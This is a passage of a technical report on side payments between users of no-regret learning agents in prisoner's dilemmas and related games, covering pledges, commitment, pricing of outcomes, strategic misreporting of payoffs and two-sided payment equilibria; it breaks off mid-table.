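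The search also costs money. Under their method, agent 2 cooperates in about half the rounds and receives about 1 a round in payments. Player 1 gets 2 from the game when agent 2 cooperates and 1/3 when it defects, for an average of about 7/6. Subtracting the payments leaves about 1/6 a round, half of what player 1 would earn by not paying. The loss becomes negligible if the search is a small enough share of the run, but it may be too much for a user with only a few thousand rounds. Zhang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the total payment needed to learn a game can't be much lower than the number of rounds needed implies.

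A payer that keeps adjusting its payments is also outside the payment game. Although agent 2 can't bargain, player 2 can influence what the search finds. The method recovers the payoffs that the agent learns from, which may differ from the true ones. The guarantee therefore protects the principal against unusual learning algorithms, but not against a user who expects the search. Like Kolumbus and Nisan's firm with its false cost, player 2 could tell its agent that cooperating is worth 1 less than it really is. The search would then find a price of 4/3. If player 1 paid it, player 2 would earn 4/3 instead of 1/3, and player 1 would keep just under 2/3, still nearly twice what it gets without payments.

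*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) studies a setting where one player pays another, whose choices affect the payer, while both are still learning their own preferences. The paper concerns the Coase theorem, which holds that parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and transaction costs are low. Textbooks usually assume that both parties already know their own payoffs and each other's.

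*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) avoids the search by having each player set its payment using only its own payoffs. In every round, each player pays the other its payoff minus the lowest payoff it could have received for the same action. In the example, when agent 1 defects, it gets 2 if agent 2 cooperates and 1/3 if agent 2 defects, so it pays 5/3 for cooperation and nothing for defection. The 5/3 is far more than the 1/3 agent 2 gives up by cooperating, and agent 2 quickly learns to cooperate.

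When both players use this rule, each agent is in effect rewarded for raising welfare. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar prove that at some point within T rounds, their learning procedure reaches a state in which no player could expect to gain more than order T^(−1/6) by changing its action. But players don't always have a reason to follow the rule. In some games, a player can gain by withdrawing its payments and changing its action at the same time. If player 1 alone used the rule in the example, it would pass on its entire gain and be left with 1/3 a round, the same as if it had paid nothing.

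## If defection is dominant, why is paying not a mistake?

Defecting is dominant for both agents in the main example, yet player 1 can raise its earnings from 1/3 a round to almost 5/3 by paying agent 2 to cooperate. That can look like a contradiction. The argument against paying would run as follows:

1. Agent 2 earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever player 1 does.
2. So agent 2 will learn to defect, whatever player 1 does.
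3. A payment that doesn't change what agent 2 does can only cost player 1 money.
4. So player 1 should never pay.

The later steps follow from step 1, but step 1 is false. Defection is dominant for agent 2 only while the payoffs are fixed, meaning that agent 2 then earns more by defecting whether agent 1 cooperates or defects. But agent 1 can also change the payoffs by paying agent 2 to cooperate. Once agent 1 pays more than 1/3 for cooperation, cooperating becomes agent 2's dominant action.

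In the cap game, Rose would be foolish to give Bill her cap for nothing, because she values it at 1, but selling it to him for 1.10 would leave her 0.10 better off. Bill would gain too. He would have two caps worth a total of 3 to him, and after paying Rose he would be left with 1.90, compared with 1 if both kept their caps.

In the long run, neither agent plays a dominated action. Agent 1 defects with or without the payment, and agent 2 plays whichever action is dominant given the payment. The only new decision is player 1's choice to pay.

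Paying nothing is not dominant in the payment game. To be dominant, it would have to be player 1's best choice against every policy player 2 might adopt, and it isn't when player 2 pays nothing, since player 1 then gets 1/3 without paying and almost 5/3 by paying. Paying can also look like a mistake if one compares player 1's payoffs outcome by outcome, because the payment lowers them at both outcomes where agent 2 cooperates and leaves them the same at the other two. But that comparison holds agent 2's action fixed, which player 1 can't do when choosing a policy.

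A similar case arises without money in a Stackelberg game, where one player (the leader) commits to an action and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. The leader can sometimes gain by committing to an action that would be dominated if both moved at once. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, suggests that most game theorists would regard this as a different game, because it changes who moves when and what they know. The payment game likewise differs from the dilemma that the agents play.

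### Committing one's own agent

One reason to pay is to commit one's own agent to an action. The following game, Conitzer's example with 1 added to each of the row player's payoffs, shows how this works. U stands for up and D for down, not defect.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

U is dominant for row, by a margin of 1. Column does better playing L against U and R against D. No-regret agents therefore settle on (U, L), where row earns 2. Row would prefer the 3 it gets at (D, R), but its agent won't stay there, since U would earn 4 against R. Announcing D wouldn't help either because, as Conitzer notes, row would still have a reason to play U afterwards, and column would expect that.

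Row's user can instead make a pledge, which is a promise to pay the other side if its own agent takes a stated action. Suppose the pledge is to pay column 2 whenever row's agent plays U:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Row plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Now D is dominant for row's agent, again by 1. Column's incentives don't change, because it receives the 2 whether it plays L or R. Row's agent learns to play D, column's agent learns to respond with R, and row's earnings rise from 2 to 3. Row owes nothing at (D, R), so it pays nothing in the long run.

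The pledge does cost something early on. If row's agent runs Hedge for 10,000 rounds, it plays U at most about 177 times on average, by the regret bound. The payments would total at most about 353, or 0.035 a round. The pledge also has to stay in force, since without it row's agent would drift back to U.

Kolumbus and colleagues generalize this in Theorem 6.2, which covers finite two-player games whose only coarse correlated equilibrium is a single pair of actions. If the players' payoffs in the Stackelberg outcome depend on who leads, at least one user can gain by starting to pay, whichever no-regret agents the users have.

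The proof compares a player's payoff from leading with its payoff in the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is what the agents learn when nobody pays. A leader can always commit to its equilibrium action, so leading is never worse than the equilibrium. If the two Stackelberg outcomes differ, at least one of them is not the equilibrium, and the player who leads in that outcome does strictly better than in the equilibrium (ties aside). That player's user pledges to make a large payment whenever its agent plays anything other than the leader's action. Its agent learns to play that action, and the other agent learns the best reply. In the example, the outcome is (D, R) if row leads and (U, L) if column leads, so row is the one who gains.

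A Stackelberg follower normally has to observe the leader's commitment, but column's agent doesn't need to know about the pledge because it adapts to what row's agent does. The result assumes that the other user makes no payments. If both users can make pledges, each can try to lead.

A pledge can also reduce welfare. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. If only player 1 swerves, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If only player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if neither does. Player 1 pledges to pay player 2 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Going straight is then dominant for player 1, so player 2 swerves. Player 1 gets 2 and pays nothing,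 but welfare is 2, compared with 3 if only player 1 had swerved.

### Buying the other agent's action

Commitment doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. If player 1 commits to cooperating, agent 2's best reply is to defect, and player 1 gets 0. If player 1 commits to defecting, agent 2 still defects, and player 1 gets 1/3. A random mixture gives player 1 something in between. The same holds for player 2, so the Stackelberg outcome is (D, D) whoever leads, and Theorem 6.2 doesn't apply.

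The theorem never applies when both players have a dominant action, because the follower plays the same action whatever the leader does. Kolumbus and colleagues say that it extends to games with strictly dominant strategies. This is true of games like row and column's, where only one player has such a strategy.

Player 1 therefore needs another reason to pay, which is to buy agent 2's cooperation. The price depends on what agent 2 gives up. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who can commit both to an action and to payments. A leader who plays a₁ and wants the follower to play a₂ must pay

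price = max over a of u₂(a₁, a) − u₂(a₁, a₂),

where u₂ is the follower's payoff. This is the difference between the follower's best payoff against a₁ and its payoff from a₂. The leader can work out the price of every outcome, subtract it from its own payoff there, and choose the outcome that leaves the most.

Kolumbus and colleagues derive the same long-run cost for users of no-regret agents. The formula leaves out what the payer's own agent would gain by deviating, because a pledge can offset that gain at no cost. An outside party that wanted (D, R) in row and column's game would have to pay 1 per round to row's agent to make up for not playing U, but row's own user can get the same outcome for nothing.

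The table applies the formula to both games, leaving out the small margin ε that a payer adds to any positive price:

| Game and leader | Outcome | Leader's payoff | Price | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column's game, row leads | (U, L) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | (U, R) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| | (D, L) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | (D, R) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, player 1 leads | (C, C) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
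| | (C, D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | (D, C) | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| | (D, D) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In the dilemma, player 1 gets at most the 1/3 it already has from any outcome with a price of zero. It can gain only at (D, C), where it has to pay every round. In the other game, row can go from 2 to 3 for free. It could also let its agent keep playing U and pay a little over 1 a round for R, which would leave it just under 3. So row happens to have both reasons to pay, while player 1 in the dilemma has only one.

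Some games require commitment and payment together. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give one in which the leader chooses between Top and Bottom and the follower has three actions. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Follower plays Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Follower plays Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Follower plays Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

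Bottom is dominant for the leader, the follower responds with Middle, and the leader gets 0. The leader would get 2 at (Bottom, Left), but the follower would lose 2 by playing Left, so compensating the follower would use up the leader's entire gain. Committing to a strategy without paying doesn't work either, because the follower prefers Right to Left if the leader plays Bottom with any positive probability.

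The solution is for the leader to commit to playing Top a third of the time and to pay 1 at (Bottom, Left). Playing Top makes Middle less attractive, which lowers the average payment needed to induce Left from 2 a round to 2/3. The follower then gets 2/3 from each of its actions, so a slightly larger payment would make it prefer Left. The leader averages 1/3 after payments.

### Why not just reprogram one's own agent?

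A user could also commit its agent by giving it false payoffs, as in the earlier work by Kolumbus and Nisan. In row and column's game, row's user could tell its agent that D is worth more than U whatever column does. The agents would settle on (D, R), and row would earn 3 without promising any payment.

A less extreme lie can earn row even more. Kolumbus and Nisan analyze a game with the same payoffs for row and the same incentives for column. If row's user tells its agent that (D, L) is worth 5 instead of 1, row's agent plays D half the time and column's agent plays L a quarter of the time. Row's true earnings again average 3. As the false value rises, column's agent plays L less often, and row's earnings approach 3.5. This is also the limit of what row could get by committing to a random mixture, because column still prefers R as long as row plays U slightly less than half the time. If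 column's user misreports too, row can lose the extra 1/2, as in the epsilon-equilibrium that Kolumbus and Nisan describe, where row earns about 3.

Kolumbus and Nisan point out that a user can't gain from giving its own agent false payoffs when the other agent has a dominant action, as both agents do in the prisoner's dilemma. False payoffs could make agent 1 cooperate, defect or mix the two in any pattern, but they can't change what agent 2 earns from its own actions. Agent 2 still loses 1/3 each time it cooperates, so it learns to defect. Player 1 then gets 1/3 in each round when agent 1 defects and 0 when it cooperates, so player 1 can't do better than reporting its true payoffs. A payment can change agent 2's behavior because it changes the earnings that agent 2 learns from.

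### Could the payee raise the price?

Player 1 gains nothing by misreporting here, but player 2 can misreport to raise the payment, as in the earlier example where it overstated its loss from cooperating by 1.

More generally, suppose player 2 tells its agent that cooperating is worth m less than it really is. Agent 2 then cooperates only if the payment exceeds 1/3 + m. Player 2 doesn't bear the false cost, so it keeps the whole payment. Player 1 is left with 5/3 − m, again ignoring the small margin:

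| False cost m | Price | Player 1 keeps | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| just under 4/3 | just under 5/3 | just over 1/3 | just under 5/3 |

Player 1 can always get 1/3 by not paying, so player 2 can't push the false cost to 4/3 or beyond. Just below that limit, the original split is reversed, and player 2 takes almost the whole gain. In general, the price can rise to just under the payer's T − P. Welfare is 2 at every price in the table. The objection is therefore a serious one about who gains from paying, but it doesn't show that player 1 should never pay, because player 1 still gains at any price it would accept.

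Player 2 also has little to lose by exaggerating, because it earns only 1/3 + ε if it is honest and still earns 1/3 if it exaggerates so much that player 1 stops paying.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) is the closest published parallel, though it has no payments. It studies a leader who learns about the follower from its responses and then chooses the best commitment. By faking its responses, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin value, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does. In the dilemma, player 1's maximin value is 1/3, the same as the limit in the table.

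In one of their examples, the leader gets 1 if both players choose their first action and nothing otherwise. The follower gets 0.1 whenever it plays its second action. If it plays its first, it gets 1 when the leader plays her second action and 0 when she plays her first. With an honest follower, the leader plays her first action 90% of the time, and the follower earns 0.1. If the follower behaves as though its second action were worth 1, the leader can end up always playing her second action, in which case the follower earns 1 and the leader nothing.

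A payer would find this kind of deception hard to detect, because agent 2's play reflects only the payoffs it was given. To spot a false cost, player 1 would need another source of information about player 2's business.

How much player 2 can gain depends on who commits first. If player 1 fixes its offer at 1/3 + ε, a false cost larger than ε only makes agent 2 reject the offer, so player 2 does best by being honest. If player 2 sets up its agent first and player 1 adjusts its offer to what the agent will accept, player 2 can take almost everything.

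If both choose at once and only player 1 can pay, many prices are possible. For example, player 1 might offer 1 while player 2 sets a false cost just under 2/3. A noticeably lower offer or a noticeably higher false cost would make agent 2 defect, so neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. Paying nothing can also be an equilibrium. If player 2 sets a false cost of 2, player 1 does best by not paying, and as long as player 1 doesn't pay, player 2 gains nothing by lowering the false cost.

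Kolumbus and colleagues leave all of this out of the payment game, where agents learn from their true net earnings. In that game, player 2 can't raise the price by making cooperation costlier for its own agent. If player 2 commits to paying player 1 1 unit whenever agent 2 cooperates, agent 2 will cooperate only if paid more than 4/3, but player 1 gets 1 of that back, so the net price is still 1/3.

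## In which dilemmas is paying profitable, and what does the payer buy?

In the main example, agent 2's cooperation is worth 5/3 to player 1 and lowers agent 2's own payoff by only 1/3, so a wide range of payments would benefit both. In other dilemmas the range is narrower. In some of them player 1 does better to buy mutual cooperation, and in others to buy nothing. For a symmetric dilemma, where both players have the same T, R, P and S, a simple condition distinguishes these cases. The derivation below is new to this report, though it overlaps with two lemmas by Kolumbus and colleagues. It assumes that only player 1 can pay, and its prices omit the small margin ε.

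To get (D, C), player 1 pays for agent 2's cooperation as in the main example. The price is P − S, which is what agent 2 loses by cooperating with a defector, and player 1 keeps

T − (P − S) = T + S − P.

To get (C, C), player 1 has to pay T − R, since agent 2 could earn T by defecting against a cooperator and earns only R by cooperating. Agent 1 would also rather defect, so player 1 adds a pledge to pay player 2 a large amount whenever agent 1 defects. The pledge costs nothing in the long run, and player 1 keeps

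R − (T − R) = 2R − T.

Gupta and Schewe (2015), in *It Pays to Pay in Bi-Matrix Games*, illustrate this combination with an arms race. The stronger country pledges not to arm and offers the weaker one a trade advantage if it doesn't arm either. They think the main obstacle is whether the weaker country trusts the pledge, not the size of the incentive. The payment game assumes that policies are binding, so this obstacle does not arise.

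Here is what player 1 earns per round in four dilemmas:

| T, R, P, S | Buying (D, C) | Buying (C, C) | Not paying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | (D, C) |
| 3, 2, 0, −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | (D, C) |
| 1.5, 1.4, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 | (C, C) |
| 1.8, 1.3, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | Not paying |

Player 1 earns P without paying, so buying (D, C) is profitable if T + S > 2P, and buying (C, C) is profitable if 2R > T + P.

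### Why no other policy does better

Player 1 has many other options, such as paying for cooperation only some of the time, steering the agents into a mixture of outcomes, or changing its payments as they learn. None of these can beat the best entry in the table in the long run, because agent 2 can always defect.

A no-regret agent earns on average at least what constant defection would have earned against the same moves, apart from a regret term that goes to zero. When agent 1 cooperates, defecting would earn agent 2 at least T. When agent 1 defects, it would earn agent 2 at least P. (It could earn more if player 1 also paid for defection, but never less, because payments can't be negative.) Player 1 gets whatever part of the welfare agent 2 doesn't, which is at most:

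| Outcome | Welfare | Agent 2's payoff from defecting | Left for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 2R | T | 2R − T |
| (C, D) | T + S | T | S |
| (D, C) | T + S | P | T + S − P |
| (D, D) | 2P | P | P |

Suppose that the four outcomes occur in shares a, b, c and d of the rounds, in the order of the table, and that agent 2's average regret is r. Then

player 1's average ≤ a(2R − T) + bS + c(T + S − P) + dP + r.

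The shares add up to 1, so everything except r is a weighted average of four amounts and can't exceed the largest of them. The largest is never S, because P is bigger. As r goes to zero, player 1 therefore gets at most the largest of T + S − P, 2R − T and P, and each of these is available, up to the margin, from one of the choices above. Paying is profitable exactly when T + S > 2P or 2R > T + P. If neither holds, every payment policy leaves player 1 with P or less. (The same maximum is what Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, call a player's "solo payoff".)

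The argument assumes nothing about agent 1. Player 1 could pick its moves by hand or revise its payments every round, and the limit would still hold. The argument requires that agent 2 has low regret and that player 1 can't impose fines. With large enough fines, player 1 could make defection arbitrarily unattractive and would not need to pay for cooperation.

Random mixtures can't help in a dilemma, though they did in the Top and Bottom game from Sauerberg and Oesterheld. In that game, the follower's best action depends on what the leader does. If the leader plays Top a third of the time, a follower who knew each move in advance could average 4/3 without payments, but one who has to pick a single action gets only 2/3. The leader gains from this uncertainty because it has to compensate the follower for less. In a dilemma, agent 2's best alternative is to defect whatever agent 1 does, so not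 knowing agent 1's move doesn't lower agent 2's payoff from that alternative.

### When is mutual cooperation the better buy?

Subtracting one payoff from the other gives

(T + S − P) − (2R − T) = 2(T − R) − (P − S).

If agent 1 defects instead of cooperating, player 1 gains T − R from the game, and the price of agent 2's cooperation changes from T − R to P − S. Paying for (D, C) is therefore better for player 1 than paying for (C, C), unless P − S is at least twice T − R.

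In the cap game, T − R and P − S are both 1. Buying the other player's cap leaves the payer with 2, while paying the other player to swap leaves 1, no more than keeping one's own cap and paying nothing. The payer also does better by defecting in any dilemma where a player gives up the same amount by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the table's (3, 2, 0, −1) dilemma, for example, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 3. Player 1 can buy that cooperation for 1 and keep 2, and has no reason to cooperate in return.

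Mutual cooperation is the better outcome to pay for when defecting gains an agent little against a cooperator but saves it from a large loss against a defector. In the dilemma with payoffs 1.5, 1.4, 1 and 0, defecting gains 0.1 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Getting agent 2 to cooperate therefore costs the payer 0.1 if the payer cooperates and 1 if it defects.

With a margin of 0.1, player 1 could use this policy: pay 0.2 at (C, C), nothing at (C, D), 3.1 at (D, C) and 2 at (D, D). The 2 is the pledge, which agent 1 pays whenever it defects. The other 1.1 at (D, C) covers agent 2's loss from cooperating with a defector, plus the margin. The agents then learn from these payoffs:

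| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 1.2, 1.6 | 0, 1.5 |
| Player 1 plays D | −1.6, 3.1 | −1, 3 |

Cooperating is now dominant for both agents. In the long run, player 1 pays only the 0.2 and earns 1.2 a round instead of 1. The larger amounts matter only while the agents are learning. If both run Hedge for 10,000 rounds with the learning rate used earlier, agent 2 defects about 295 times and agent 1 at most about 30 times. Player 1 still averages at least 1.15.

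Any symmetric dilemma can be rescaled so that T is 1 and S is 0, which leaves only P and R to vary. If all pairs with P below R are equally likely, player 1 buys (D, C) in 5/8 of dilemmas, buys (C, C) in 1/4 and pays nothing in the remaining 1/8. This suggests that paying is useless in a fairly small share of possible dilemmas, but the figures don't predict how often each case arises in practice, because real dilemmas aren't drawn from a uniform distribution.

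The last row of the table, with payoffs 1.8, 1.3, 1 and 0, is in that corner. Mutual cooperation would raise welfare from 2 to 2.6, but agent 1 can't profit from it. Agent 2 would have to earn 1.8 to keep cooperating with a cooperator. That is 0.8 more than it earns at (D, D), which exceeds the total welfare increase of 0.6.

This example also shows why the payer has to compare a purchase with mutual defection. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu and colleagues say that a payer is willing to pay up to the loss it would suffer if the other player deviated. At (C, C), agent 2 would gain 0.5 by defecting and reduce player 1's payoff by 1.3. Paying 0.5 to prevent this is worthwhile for player 1 if agent 1 is going to cooperate anyway. But player 1 can also let its own agent defect. If both agents defect, player 1 earns 1 without paying, compared with 0.8 if it pays for mutual cooperation.

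### Who gets the surplus?

If player 1 buys (D, C), player 2 gets S from the game and a payment of P − S, for a total of P. Player 2 would have earned P without payments, so player 1 gets the entire increase in welfare, apart from the margin. If player 1 buys (C, C), player 2 gets R from the game and a payment of T − R, for a total of T, which is what it would earn by defecting against a cooperator in every round.

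When the payer buys (C, C), the payee always earns more than the payer, because T is greater than 2R − T. In the (1.5, 1.4, 1, 0) dilemma, the payer ends up with 1.3 and the payee with 1.5. When the payer makes a profitable purchase of (D, C), the payer earns more. In the (5, 3, 1, 0) dilemma, the payer gets 4 and the payee 1. A user would therefore prefer to be the payee in the first dilemma and the payer in the second.

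Payers often pass up mutual cooperation, even when it produces the most welfare, because a large share goes to the payee. If player 1's own agent cooperates, agent 2 could earn T rather than P by defecting, and player 1 has to match that. Buying (D, C) is profitable exactly when it produces more welfare than (D, D), but buying (C, C) is profitable only if it increases welfare by more than T − P. In the (5, 3, 1, 0) dilemma, player 1 buys (D, C), which produces a welfare of 5, even though (C, C) would produce 6.

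A payer can also be indifferent between two deals that leave the payee with very different payoffs. The main example in Gupta and Schewe's *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* (2018) is a dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −8 and −10. Buying (C, C) for 1 leaves the payer with −2, and so does buying (D, C) for 2. The payee gets 0 from the first deal and −8 from the second. Gupta and Schewe call (C, C) the only optimal deal for the payer, which overlooks the tie. But they also argue that a payer who relies on the payee to break ties in the payer's favor should do the same for the payee, which would select (C, C).

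Over a limited run with learning agents, a payer who cares only about its own earnings would instead lean towards (D, C) to break the tie. If agent 2 defects by mistake, the payer gets −10 if its own agent cooperates and −8 if its own agent defects. Agent 1 can also learn to defect without a pledge.

The tie disappears in another example from Gupta and Schewe (2015), which uses a dilemma with payoffs 1, 1 − ε, ε and 0 to argue that incentives can bring both players close to the best possible payoff. If ε is 0.1, buying (C, C) leaves the payer with 0.8 and the payee with 1. Buying (D, C) leaves the payer with 0.9 and the payee with the 0.1 it had to begin with, so a self-interested payer would buy (D, C).

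### What an outside sponsor would pay

The prices above are closely related to those in an older problem, where the money comes from outside the game. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a sponsor who can't change the rules or fine anyone, but can make promises of payment that everyone believes. The sponsor assumes only that players avoid dominated actions. An outcome has a k-implementation if the sponsor can bring it about while paying at most k.

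Sometimes k is zero. Suppose two players each choose between a fast server and a slow one. A player alone on the fast server gets 6 and a player alone on the slow one gets 4, but if they share a server, each gets half as much. The sponsor wants them to use different servers. It promises player 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and player 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. These promises make the fast server dominant for player 1 and the slow one dominant for player 2. The players therefore choose different servers, and the sponsor pays nothing.

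In general, the sponsor has to pay each player what that player could gain by deviating from the desired outcome, so the price is

k(z) = Σ over players i of [max over x of uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],

where z is the outcome and z₋ᵢ is what the players other than i do in it. To make the desired actions dominant, the sponsor may need to promise larger amounts at other outcomes, but those outcomes don't occur and the promises are never called in. The price is zero exactly when nobody gains by deviating, which is to say when z is a Nash equilibrium.

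In a prisoner's dilemma, (D, D) is the only outcome that requires no payment. Reaching (D, C) costs P − S, and reaching (C, C) costs 2(T − R) because both agents have to be paid.

The formula is enough to price a single outcome. When a sponsor would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest way to ensure one of them is much harder. *Game Implementation* (2022) proves that this problem is NP-hard even with two players, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every game. The bound on player 1's earnings avoids this difficulty for the dilemma because it covers mixtures of outcomes as well as single outcomes.

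Lemma 5.3 of Kolumbus and colleagues gives the price when the payer is also a player. The payer's long-run cost per round for an outcome y is the sponsor's price, k(y), minus what the payer's own agent could gain by deviating from y, because a pledge offsets that gain at no long-run cost. For (C, C), this halves the price from 2(T − R) to T − R. In the (5, 3, 1, 0) dilemma, a sponsor would spend 4 a round on mutual cooperation, and player 1 would spend 2.

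Lemma 5.4 says when such a purchase is profitable. Let x be what the agents play without payments and let w be welfare. A user gains by inducing y if

w(y) − w(x) > Σ over the other players j of [j's best payoff against y − uⱼ(x)].

The amount in brackets, which Kolumbus and colleagues call "comparative regret", is how much more player j must earn at y than it earns now. In a symmetric dilemma, x is (D, D). For (D, C), agent 2's best payoff is P, the same as it earns now, so the condition is T + S − 2P > 0. For (C, C), its best payoff is T, so the condition is 2R − 2P > T − P. These are the two conditions derived earlier. Kolumbus and colleagues note that the converse also holds, so if a user gains by inducing y, the inequality must hold. The converse covers only policies that lead to a single outcome, but the bound on player 1's earnings rules out every other policy too.

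Their Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to the outcome with the highest welfare, which is (C, C) in the (5, 3, 1, 0) dilemma. That outcome would raise welfare by 4, but agent 2's earnings would also have to rise by 4. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a gain, even though player 1 can quadruple its earnings by buying (D, C).

### How much welfare do payments recover?

Kolumbus and colleagues measure the effect on welfare with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. A ratio of 1 means no welfare is lost. In a dilemma without payments, the two ratios are equal because (D, D) is the only equilibrium, and they can be arbitrarily large. If R is 100, P is 1 and S is 0, for instance, both are at least 100, because mutual cooperation produces 100 times as much welfare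 as mutual defection.

According to their Appendix A, which sets S to 0 and P to 1, no user has a profitable payment if T is at most 2, so the agents stay at (D, D). Mutual cooperation would produce a total of 2R, which is less than 2T and therefore less than 4, while mutual defection produces 2, so both ratios are below 2. If T is greater than 2, there are two equilibria, and in each, one user buys (D, C). Total welfare is then T, and since 2R is less than 2T, both ratios are again below 2.

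The claim about T up to 2 is wrong because it leaves out the purchase of (C, C). In the (1.5, 1.4, 1, 0) dilemma, agent 1 can raise its earnings from 1 to almost 1.3 by buying (C, C). Lemma 5.4 in the same paper allows this purchase, since welfare rises by 0.8, which exceeds agent 2's comparative regret of 0.5. For any T up to 2, buying (C, C) is profitable whenever R is in the upper half of the range between 1 and T.

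Buying mutual cooperation can also be more profitable when T is greater than 2. If T is 3 and R is 2.8, the payer keeps 2 by buying (D, C) and 2.6 by buying (C, C). The payer would therefore switch to (C, C), so the appendix's equilibria hold only if R is at most T − 1/2.

These mistakes don't make payments look better than they are. When only one user can pay, both end up with at least P, and a payer who chooses (C, C) achieves the highest possible welfare, so the ratio is 1. The limit of 2 therefore still holds for one-sided payments when S is 0 and P is 1.

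It doesn't hold for every symmetric dilemma, because adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratios. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1.9, player 1 keeps 1.1 if it buys (D, C) and 1 if it buys (C, C). It therefore buys (D, C), where welfare is 1.1. Welfare at (C, C) would be 4, about 3.6 times as high. Adding 1.9 to every payoff lowers this ratio to about 1.6 without changing either player's incentives. The conditions for profitable payments stay the same because they compare differences between payoffs.

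When the players' payoffs differ, the payer keeps its own payoff minus what the other player gives up by cooperating. With subscripts for the players, player 1 keeps T₁ − (P₂ − S₂) from buying (D, C) and R₁ − (T₂ − R₂) from buying (C, C). In the main example, these are the 5/3 and 1/3 already found. Player 2 would lose 2/3 a round if it bought (C, C) there, because player 1 gives up 4/3 when it cooperates with a cooperator.

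Asymmetry can make the price of anarchy much worse. Kolumbus and colleagues point out that if both users can profit by buying the other agent's cooperation, welfare depends heavily on which user pays. In the main example, welfare is twice as high when player 1 pays as when player 2 does. If player 1's temptation were 100 instead of 2, it would be 100 times as high.

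## What happens when both users can pay?

In the main example, each user would rather be the payer than the payee. Once both can pay, player 1 needs to do more than offer 1/3 + ε whenever agent 2 cooperates. Player 2 can return that money each time, so that agent 2 goes back to defecting, and can offer agent 1 a little more than 1/3 to cooperate. Play then settles on (C, D), and player 2 is the payer.

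To prevent this, Kolumbus and colleagues have player 1 add a pledge. Agent 1 pays 1/3 + ε at (D, C), as before, and also pays the maximum amount, M, whenever it cooperates. If player 2 pays nothing, the agents learn from these payoffs:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2/3 − M, 2/3 + M | −M, 1 + M |
| Player 1 plays D | 5/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε | 1/3, 1/3 |

Agent 1 defects, agent 2 learns to cooperate, and the pledge costs nothing in the long run. But the pledge stops player 2 from buying agent 1's cooperation. The most player 2 can offer for it is M, which only refunds the pledge. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 would then get 2/3 from cooperating and 5/3 − ε from defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 would get 0 from cooperating and 1/3 from defecting. Defecting is still dominant, so player 2 can't earn more than the 1/3 + ε it gets by paying nothing.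 Player 1 can't earn more than 5/3 while player 2 pays nothing. Neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy, so this is an epsilon-equilibrium.

The argument requires both users to have the same cap. If player 2's cap exceeded player 1's by more than 1/3, player 2 could refund the pledge, offer agent 1 slightly more than 1/3 on top, and take over as the payer.

### When the pledge fails

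Kolumbus and colleagues say that the mirror image, with player 2 as the payer, is also an epsilon-equilibrium. In this matrix it isn't, because of a tie. As the payer, player 2 has 1 − 1/3 − ε left at (C, D), which is slightly less than the 2/3 it would get at (C, C) if player 1 refunded its pledge. Agent 2 can therefore be made to prefer cooperating with a cooperator, and player 1 can take advantage of this by promising M after every outcome except (C, D). With M at 10 and ε at 0.01, the agents learn from these payoffs:

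| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.343, 0.657 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2, 0 | −9.667, 10.333 |

No single outcome is stable when both users can pay. In the only long-run pattern that leaves neither agent with regret, agent 1 cooperates 99.9% of the time and agent 2 cooperates 88% of the time. Player 1's average payoff is 0.63, compared with 0.34 if it only accepts player 2's payments.

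The pledge protects a payer whose gain from defecting against a cooperator is larger than the price it pays. For player 1, the gain is 4/3 and the price is 1/3. For player 2, both are 1/3, so the same pledge with player 2 as the payer would work if player 2's temptation payoff were even slightly above 1. In a symmetric dilemma, the condition is T − R > P − S.

The dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 meets this condition, so either user can be the payer in equilibrium. If both adopt the payer's policy, each agent faces a charge of M for cooperating and both defect. The users' choice between paying and not paying then looks like this:

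| | User 2 pays | User 2 doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
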